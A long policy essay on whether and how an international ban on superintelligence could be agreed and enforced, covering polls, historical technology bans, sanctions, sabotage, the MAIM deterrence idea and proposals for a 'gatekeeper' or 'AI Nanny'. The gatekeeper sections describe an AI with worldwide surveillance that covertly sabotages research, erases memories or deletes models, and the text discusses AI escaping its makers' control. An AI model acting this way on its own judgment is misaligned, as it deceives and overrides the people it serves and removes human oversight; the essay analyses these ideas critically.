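Other governments went further than the two superpowers at the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the week for the Future of Life Institute. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents asked for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

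Two days later Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The same day, Senator Sanders unveiled the bill to ban superintelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Twenty-two countries make up little more than a tenth of the UN's members, and a declaration about human control doesn't commit anyone to stop anything. But smaller countries do have some influence through their markets. Aguirre wants every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Losing one small market would hardly matter to an American AI company, but losing the whole European Union could cost it a lot of money. This might make companies more careful, though it wouldn't stop a government that wanted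 superintelligence for its own use.

Campaigners are trying to persuade legislators one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by ControlAI, the group Miotti runs, for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* drew more than 100,000 signatures within a few months. Its supporters disagree about much else, so politicians can't easily dismiss it as the project of one party. But signing it doesn't commit anyone to inspections, a limit on training or any particular penalty, which governments would have to negotiate.

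### What the public wants

The most detailed figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute also issued the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so it has a clear interest in the result. The institute gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking what should happen.

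| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Develop no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Never develop expert-level AI | 17% |
| Halt expert-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% |
| Develop it "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
| Develop AI slowly, under heavy regulation | 73% |

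For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 64% is only about two points either way. The wording of the questions matters more, because few people will say that a company should release something before anyone has shown it to be safe, and the questions don't specify who would decide whether it is safe, or how. The survey does suggest that Americans prefer a halt with conditions to a permanent ban, at least for expert-level AI.

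Other pollsters have found similar unease. The Future of Life Institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In a YouGov poll a month earlier, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, while 74% worried that it would concentrate power in technology companies. Many people who support a halt may therefore care more about who controls AI than about extinction, and could turn against a treaty that gave a few officials control of the world's chips. A treaty body run by scientists might get more public support. Respondents to the institute's own poll ranked international scientific organisations first, with national governments close behind, when asked who should decide the course of advanced AI.

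These polls don't show whether people would accept what a ban requires. The institute's summary reports no question about surveillance. A fair poll would describe the inspections, the interviews with scientists, the automatic scanning of conversations with AI and the medical advances that a ban might delay before asking for an opinion. Support would probably fall, though nobody knows how far. American polls also don't measure opinion in China.

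In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked readers which of the twelve futures in his book they preferred, one of which was the surveillance state. By the time he published the results, 14,866 people had answered. They chose to take part in a survey tied to a book about superintelligence, so their preferences are a poor guide to the public's.

### Technologies that people have held back

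Useful technologies can sometimes be stopped, although a common objection is that nobody can stop one as useful as AI. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, accepts that slowing the AI race may be impossible and looks for ways to oversee it instead.

Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it. Restraint was easy because cloning often fails, most people find it repugnant, and parents have other ways to have children. The related ban on editing the genes of future children was less successful. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A single violation like his could defeat the purpose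 of a ban on superintelligence.

Chemical weapons are a closer comparison because many of their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. Under the convention that took effect in 1997, inspectors visit civilian factories as well as military sites. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The convention survived, partly because these weapons are not much use against soldiers with protective equipment, so other armies didn't feel they had to follow Syria. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret programme despite it.

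Nuclear testing shows that a ban works better when violations are easy to detect. Countries carried out some 2,000 tests in the half-century after 1945. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests never took effect, because the United States, China and several other countries did not ratify it, but in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea tested a weapon. Seismic stations around the world can pick up an underground explosion, so a country that tests in secret can expect to be caught. The established nuclear powers also had little to lose by stopping, since they already had working weapons and could study them with computers, whereas AI developers have no such substitute for a large training run.

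Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists more examples of technologies that societies have resisted in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including geoengineering, nuclear power and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. The vaccine case is good evidence that societies can resist a valuable technology, and that doing so can be a mistake.

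In *Paths Untaken*, an essay from the same year, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that such restraint is more common than people think. Abandoned technologies leave fewer traces than successful ones, so progress looks more inevitable than it was. Maas is right about this bias, but it doesn't show how often people have given up something they badly wanted, since some abandoned projects were too expensive or didn't work.

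### How AI differs

The successful bans mostly covered things that governments could do without. When a weapon seemed essential, governments usually agreed to limit it instead of giving it up. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now, yet nine states still have them. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Still, nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

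AI seems essential to generals and companies. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $600 billion at that year's prices, and their owners expect to earn that money back. No banned weapon had an industry of this size behind it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets to tell what a system was for.

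A ban on superintelligence avoids part of this problem. MIRI's inspectors would not need to know whether a large model was meant for military or civilian use, because the treaty forbids training it in either case. Companies could also keep selling the AI they have, so they would lose future improvements but not their whole business. Nobody has a superintelligence to give up yet. Governments similarly banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, though those lasers were worth far less than superintelligence might be.

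The comparison with nuclear weapons depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A government can aim a missile at an enemy, but a superintelligence that didn't follow orders would endanger the country that built it, so a government would give up no military advantage by agreeing to a ban. If governments come to believe they can control a superintelligence, the history of nuclear weapons suggests they will accept limits at best. Alignment research could therefore make a ban harder to agree on, though also less necessary.

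### The best case against seeking a ban

Opponents of a ban can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still argue that secretive governments will keep developing it after law-abiding ones stop, so a treaty could leave the technology with whoever is best at hiding it. They can also argue that a ban would mean fewer new medicines, less economic growth and more intrusive policing for everyone, and that demanding one might use up political support for smaller measures that would actually happen.

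Powerful companies and governments might also use a ban for their own ends. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but says they must not become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. A ban on larger models would favour the companies that already have the largest ones. China could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to freeze the race while it was ahead.

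Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race could be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before human-level AI, when governments don't know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Kreps is mainly concerned with war between states. Her argument is much less convincing if the main danger is that nobody can control the resulting AI, because a faster race would bring that danger sooner.

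Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that made military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because governments would pay more for approved systems and might shut unapproved ones out of their markets. A cartel is probably easier to achieve than a ban and could make war less likely. But it would let companies build a civilian superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous as a military one if it escaped its makers' control.

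The case against a ban is strongest for someone who thinks the risk of losing control is small. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still doubt that a treaty would work, but has good reason to find out whether it would. The United States and China could start by letting each other's inspectors count the chips in one data centre in each country. They would learn whether such inspections are possible, and neither would have to stop training AI models.

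## Enforcing a ban on those who refuse

Some countries may never sign a ban on superintelligence, and others may sign and cheat. The other countries' options depend mostly on who refuses. A small country with two or three large data centres is vulnerable to every kind of pressure. The United States and China each have millions of AI chips and a large nuclear arsenal, so trying to force either of them to stop could start a world war.

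*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, sets out members' obligations to one another when dealing with outsiders. Members would deny non-members any chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. They would also have to help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" to stop projects in those countries. With the United States and China both in the treaty, a country that refused to join would have no powerful protector. A council of fifteen states would make most decisions by majority vote. Neither superpower could block those decisions alone, as either could under Scher and colleagues' draft, but a superpower that lost a vote could still ignore the result.

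### Export controls

The mildest step is to stop selling chips to the country, which members could do at once. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the supply chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

But the chips already in the country keep working. Suppose a fifth of the original stock wears out each year and isn't replaced, while local researchers keep improving their methods. The table shows what the remaining chips could achieve, with the starting level set to 1.

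| Years after the cut-off | Chips left | If methods improve 3-fold a year | If methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 10.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

An isolated country would probably be closer to the slower rate. But even a perfect embargo would barely weaken it for four years, and smugglers get around real embargoes. They supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Falling black-market prices would be an early sign that an embargo was failing. Later signs would be locally made chips, or new models too capable for the hardware the country is supposed to have.

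### Sanctions

Trade and financial sanctions, which hurt the whole economy, sometimes work, but slowly. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 after more than a decade of sanctions. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, three years after the United States and Europe cut off much of its oil trade. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006, but it carried out five more tests by 2017.

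A country with a thousand H100s needs only about a month to break MIRI's training limit, so sanctions are useful mainly as a threat made in advance, or against a project that is still years from finishing. They also need to come with a reward for giving in. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves. Access to supervised chips would be a reward of this kind. Libya is a discouraging example. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear weapons program, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. North Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their weapons.

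If the country's trade shifts to partners that ignore the sanctions while its data centres keep growing, the pressure isn't working.

### Cyber sabotage

The best-known case of sabotage by computer is Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. By the time security researchers discovered it in 2010, it had probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months and had around 19,000 installed by 2013. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran then removed about 13,000.

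MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, uses that 11% loss to argue that a similar attack on AI hardware would only slow a project down. The arithmetic supports this, since a 30-day training run would take about 34 days if a worm destroyed 11% of a cluster's chips. Attackers could corrupt the training instead, but developers watch a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, unrestricted spying, hacking and even missile strikes never halted AI development.

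Sabotage may do more damage by creating doubt. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or simply claim to have done so, and American commanders might then be afraid to use them. A cyberattack can take effect within hours once the attackers are inside a network, but getting in may take months. If the developers disconnect their network, the attackers lose their access and probably much of their intelligence on the developers.

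### Physical attack

Missiles can wreck a data centre in minutes, and rebuilding it would probably take a year or more. A strike might not stop the project, though, and most of the evidence on whether it would comes from nuclear programmes.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started up, and the reactor never ran. But Saddam Hussein's government then launched a secret programme to enrich uranium at scattered sites. The programme eventually employed several thousand people. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one, though it pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Israel had more success in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor on 6 September 2007, and nobody has found good evidence that Syria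 tried to build another.

In Iran, the attacks led to a bigger war. Israel began bombing nuclear sites there on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

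Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, hitting data centres among other targets. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first disruption of its kind. Drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. About 60 cloud services were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery.

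So drones can disable a modern data centre. But Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon also urged its customers to move important work out of the region. An AI developer with other sites would move its work too. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from training AI, so the strikes are weak evidence about how a determined project would recover.

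In these cases, bombing a programme usually delayed it, and in Iraq and Iran it also made the programme harder to monitor. A secret AI project could recover faster than a nuclear one, because its researchers can copy their code and models to another site before an attack. An attack is failing if outsiders can no longer track the target's specialists and remaining chips, or if its government expels inspectors.

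Attacking a superpower's AI chips would not stop it from training AI. If the United States still has 72% of the world's AI chips, it has about 36 million H100-equivalents. An attacker who destroyed 90% of them would leave 3.6 million, enough for 37 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in a month. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

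### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Even so, the threat of sabotage might restrain the superpowers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reasoned that a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to dominate it will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

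They think this situation will arise by default, and want governments to make it safer. Rivals would discuss which projects would provoke an attack. Attacks would begin with covert sabotage and escalate in steps through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and power supplies. Rivals would also build data centres far from cities and eventually let each other inspect them. The aim is to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

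The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could attack without suffering a devastating reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses that logic in a formula. Let *V* be the gain from a successful first strike, *π* the chance of success, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. Striking first pays only if

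*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

With *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, the prize has to exceed 1,020 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 100,000 if the chance is 1%. Secure nuclear forces make the chance of success, *π*, tiny, so it is better to wait. Waiting doesn't offer the same safety in a race to AGI, because a country that has lost to an all-powerful rival can't retaliate, and if the winner fails to align its AI, both countries are ruined.

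Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because rivals would disrupt the project before it succeeded. That is a fair answer, but it depends on the sabotage working. If a project costs *C*, victory is worth *V* and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, a government that cares only about the average result will race whenever (1 − *s*)*V* > *C*. If it values victory at a hundred times the cost, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter it. A lower success rate might deter cautious leaders, because they would risk a huge investment and perhaps a war.

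MIRI concludes that sabotage alone is too weak, and that attackers would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which is far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is useful even against a rival that races anyway, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and because a rival that ignores every warning reveals its intentions.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see a superintelligence project. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new training method, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025. A government that feared such a surprise might attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem,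 with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM treats attacks on AI projects as legitimate, which makes a false alarm more likely to end in one. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it.

For now, states could probably reach a rival's AI project to sabotage it. Frontier data centres are large, give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury, and security at most AI companies was very lax when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. That may change as companies protect themselves better or spread training over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

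MAIM therefore requires governments to leave their own AI projects somewhat vulnerable, but some RAND researchers recommend the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also make the AI industry more resilient, without trying to slow AI down. These policies might well reduce the risk of war between the superpowers, but they would also make a ban on superintelligence much harder to enforce later, because data centres that can survive a Chinese attack can also survive an attack by a treaty's enforcers.

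**Do they know where the line is?** Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney's main objection, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is that a country could approach such a line in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. Events since then support them, because AI has gradually taken over more of the research and no government has treated any particular month as the moment to act.

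Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But the grid's enemies know what to avoid, while an AI company that automates a little more of its research every month may not notice that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, while MIRI fears it could happen too quickly for rivals to respond. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. A treaty with numerical limits on training and chips would set such a line, which is a good reason to combine the threat of sabotage with an agreement instead of relying on the threat alone.

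**Can they keep the fighting limited?** Even the lower steps of escalation could be risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy document from 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Mazarr and two colleagues warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think that making the steps of escalation clear would slow bids for dominance and make the situation more stable. Delaney adds that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. In September 2025 they compared such sabotage to America's pre-emptive action against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later that action had grown into a war in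 which Iran's supreme leader died, and a nuclear-armed opponent could have done much more damage than Iran did.

A crisis over something else might also spread to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting there.

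Delaney has also put rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless;
- if so, a 60% chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months;
- if so, a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM works as described. The same numbers give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. They are one researcher's guesses, but they imply two unresolved fights between nuclear powers for every three successes, which makes MAIM hard to recommend on its own.

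### Should governments be willing to bomb data centres?

Yudkowsky made the most famous call for military enforcement in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He proposed an international moratorium on large training runs and said that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. He was proposing conventional strikes, though some readers thought he was calling for nuclear first strikes.

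Every law ultimately depends on force, and a threat that everyone believes may never have to be carried out. The argument is consistent if one accepts its premise that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, because a ban that exempts whoever refuses it would then be useless. The treaty draft on the book's website is based on the same view, and compares the danger from one superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

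The most serious objection is that a strike could start the very kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Whether to take that risk depends on four quantities. Suppose a data centre has a probability *a* of leading to human extinction, and bombing it removes a fraction *b* of that risk. The strike has a probability *w* of starting a nuclear war, which is *k* times as bad as extinction. Bombing is then worth it only if

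*a* × *b* > *w* × *k*.

If *a* is 2%, *b* is a half and *k* is a half, the strike is justified only when the chance of nuclear war is below 2%. Someone who puts *a* at 20% would accept a chance of up to 20%. Someone who keeps *a* at 2% but cares mostly about future generations might accept the same 20% chance, because survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, lowering *k* to perhaps 0.05. Much of the anger over the article comes from these differences. Most people put *a* for any one building far lower than Yudkowsky does, and they find it monstrous to treat a nuclear war as the lesser evil.

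The history of strikes is also a reason to keep *b* low. A raid that delays a project by a year and drives it underground removes little risk, unless other governments use the year to get inspectors in. If governments that refuse the ban expect air raids, they also have a strong motive to acquire nuclear weapons first.

The risk of war also depends heavily on the target. A strike on one large site in a country without nuclear weapons, with American and Chinese support, would probably stay limited. The same strike on a nuclear-armed state would not be ordinary law enforcement. A strike on the United States or China would leave so many chips intact that no realistic estimate of *b* makes it look attractive.

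Even in the easiest case, the attackers have to be right about what is in the building. The treaty draft would send disputes through a formal process first, to avoid unnecessary attacks. That helps only if the members accept its findings. In early 2003 UN inspectors were back in Iraq and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway.

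## Handing enforcement to a gatekeeper AI

Governments that enforce a ban can misread the evidence, protect their allies or lose interest. Some writers would therefore give the job to an AI. Their proposals range from a superintelligence that polices the whole world to a program that helps treaty inspectors read computer logs. An AI with more power needs less human help, but it can do more harm if its makers get its goals wrong.

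### Four designs, from most to least powerful

Tegmark's gatekeeper is a superintelligence that uses the gentlest method that works. It begins by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If researchers still try to build a rival, it discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work. Tegmark suggests that the sabotage might go unnoticed, because the gatekeeper could use microscopic machines to erase the researchers' progress from their computers and memories. Other technology could remain quite advanced. Conn gives the example of cyborgs, people who have merged with machines.

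The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian. A nanny looks after children until they grow up and then leaves, and the "AI Nanny" that Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes would protect humanity while people worked out how to create superintelligence safely. It would have:

- general intelligence roughly "as far above humans as humans are above apes";
- access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world;
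- control of a huge force of robots, and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings;
- explicit goals, with strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly raising its own intelligence;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The nanny would also help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. This role is much closer to running the world than to preventing one invention. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

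In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin argues that people need powerful AI to stop dangerous AI everywhere, but that powerful AI is itself dangerous. Turchin therefore proposes a system without general intelligence, which would be good at only a few tasks and get its power from enormous amounts of data. The machines that broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War could do nothing else, yet they gave the Allies a great advantage. A narrow "AI police" would identify people and companies doing illegal AI research and monitor every laboratory capable of it.

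Somebody would first need the power to install this police force everywhere. Turchin thinks this is most likely to be the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, which would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries and take over the world. The advantage might last no more than a year. He presents this as what a hypothetical rational agent would plan, not as a recommendation, and says it could start a world war. He would prefer a United Nations committee with the same AI police, but thinks governments are unlikely to create one without a scare such as a dangerous pandemic. Governments did not create such a committee after Covid-19, which arrived less than two years later. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) also mentions an "AI CERN", a joint international laboratory that would build an AI nanny.

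The least powerful design is an AI that only inspects, such as Scher's program for reading a company's code and experiment logs. Human inspectors would decide how to act on its reports.

| Design | Ability | How it enforces the ban | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent gatekeeper | Far above human | Persuasion, then sabotage | Never |
| AI Nanny | Above human, by the gap between humans and apes | Worldwide surveillance and robots | Within 200 years |
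| Narrow-AI police | Superhuman at a few tasks | Finds suspects for a world government | When that government decides |
| Treaty inspector | Similar to current AI | Reports to human inspectors | When the treaty ends |

### What an AI could do better than people

An AI would examine the last surveillance recording of the day as closely as the first, even after many false alarms. It wouldn't take bribes or sell secrets, and a world government that used it would need far fewer police.

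A gatekeeper that was powerful enough could also enforce the ban against the United States and China. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either country could block an inspection on its own territory, but a gatekeeper with its own robots and surveillance wouldn't need their permission. If it were reliable, it might also solve the problem of trust between them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that rivals could jointly design an AI whose goals represent a compromise, and give it the military power to enforce that compromise. In the earlier example of two rival states, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% is tempted to cheat unless its chance of getting caught exceeds about 72%. A gatekeeper that caught nearly everyone would remove the temptation, so neither government would have to rely on the other's promises.

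A gatekeeper AI might also interfere little with most of people's lives. The officers in Bostrom's panopticon could use what they saw against political opponents, whereas an AI could look for one kind of crime and discard everything else. If better methods eventually let people train dangerous models on home computers, surveillance by such an AI might be the only form of mass surveillance a free society could tolerate.

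Goertzel argues more broadly that it is impractical to stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that humans will become less and less able to keep watch. He also considers a permanent limit on technology undesirable. He concludes that people need a temporary guardian, provided that one is much easier to build than a superintelligence that can be relied on to do good. Supporters of a treaty reject his first premise because they think governments could stop at least one kind of technology. Even if that premise is right, the guardian may not be easier to build.

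### Building what the ban forbids

Goertzel's nanny would stand above humans as humans stand above apes, which would make it a superintelligence by almost any definition, though he calls it mildly superhuman. Building it or Tegmark's gatekeeper would therefore mean creating what the ban exists to prevent, using the chips, research and training runs that the ban prohibits. Rival governments would also struggle to tell a gatekeeper project from a bid for world domination. By the logic of mutual assured AI malfunction, they would have good reason to sabotage it.

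A gatekeeper AI less intelligent than the systems it is meant to prevent might be enough if it acted early. Asked how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel replies that it would be supervising people, and compares it to an intelligent person overseeing the projects of a room full of chimps. The nanny has to outwit only the builders, as long as it finds every project before the project succeeds. If it misses one, it might not be able to stop the resulting AI. Suppose 50 groups try each year, which makes 10,000 attempts in 200 years. If the nanny misses one attempt in a thousand, about ten will succeed. To keep the chance of even one success down to 1%, it can miss only about one in a million.

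Turchin's use of narrow AI avoids the need to build a superintelligence, but narrow AI may not be capable enough for enforcement. A system has to understand AI research to recognise a new route to superintelligence in unfamiliar code, and a system that understands the research well enough is close to being able to do it itself. Turchin sees a similar problem for the world government behind the AI police. Without more advanced AI, the government may fail to foresee new dangers, but if it develops such AI, it has to work out how to control it.

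Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at what is now MIRI, made a more general objection. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they argued that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a "friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligence that reliably acts in humanity's interest. A nanny AI has to understand what people mean by its instructions, keep its goals for centuries, and hold enormous power without misusing it. If its makers can do this, they may be able to build a superintelligence that does much more good than a nanny AI.

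Goertzel finds it wholly implausible that a nanny would be even harder to build than a friendly AI, as some critics claim. He thinks the most difficult part of making a friendly AI is ensuring that it keeps its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, and the nanny would hardly redesign itself at all. He also sees no reason for it to become greedy, because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology. He says the argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power applies to AIs competing with equals, and the nanny would have none.

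These replies reduce the problem but don't solve it. A nanny that never changes its goals is safe only if its makers gave it the right ones. Goertzel assumed that they would write the goals down explicitly, as in OpenCog, the type of system he was working on. He conceded that the task might be harder for an AI whose designers didn't understand its inner workings well. Today's leading models fit that description, so his premise that a nanny is by far the easier thing to build is less plausible now than it was in 2011.

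Finnveden and colleagues offer him some support. They argue that human-level AI would be enough to keep a world authority in power, so its makers would not have to align anything much smarter than themselves. An authority without competitors could also use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a single system for years before using it. But this helps only after someone has stopped the competition. During a race, a developer who spends years on tests loses to one who doesn't. A gatekeeper is therefore a poor way to establish a ban, though it might one day take over one that humans had already established.

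### What counts as interfering

Even a perfectly obedient gatekeeper needs instructions, and "interfere as little as possible" leaves out most of what they must specify. Suppose a hospital has trained a research model that finds new uses for existing drugs and saves 100 lives a year (the numbers in this example are invented). Someone could train the model further to do AI research. The gatekeeper has four options.

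| Action | Lives lost per hospital each year | Chance per hospital each year that someone builds a forbidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Watch the 200 people with access to it | 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| Secretly damage it so that further training fails | 5 | 1 in 10 million |
| Delete it | 100 | 0 |

If only one hospital has a model, it seems clear that the gatekeeper should leave it alone. But if 10,000 hospitals have one, the chance that someone builds a forbidden AI is almost 10% a year. Monitoring the staff, 2 million people in all, reduces the risk to 1% a year, which still adds up to 87% over the gatekeeper's 200 years. Secretly damaging the models lowers the 200-year risk to 18% but causes 50,000 deaths a year. Deleting them all causes a million deaths a year.

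If the gatekeeper were told to make superintelligence impossible, it would delete the models. If it only had to keep the risk below 20% over two centuries, it would secretly damage the models instead. To get a milder response, its designers would have to accept a considerable risk of failure and specify how many people's privacy is worth one life. Reasonable people disagree about that tradeoff, but a gatekeeper would apply one answer everywhere.

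Measuring interference by how much people object could make things worse, because nobody objects to sabotage they don't know about. Goertzel's rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance is a sensible protection, since most people would probably oppose secretly damaging medical models. But the rule protects minorities less, because a majority might accept the loss of one hospital's model.

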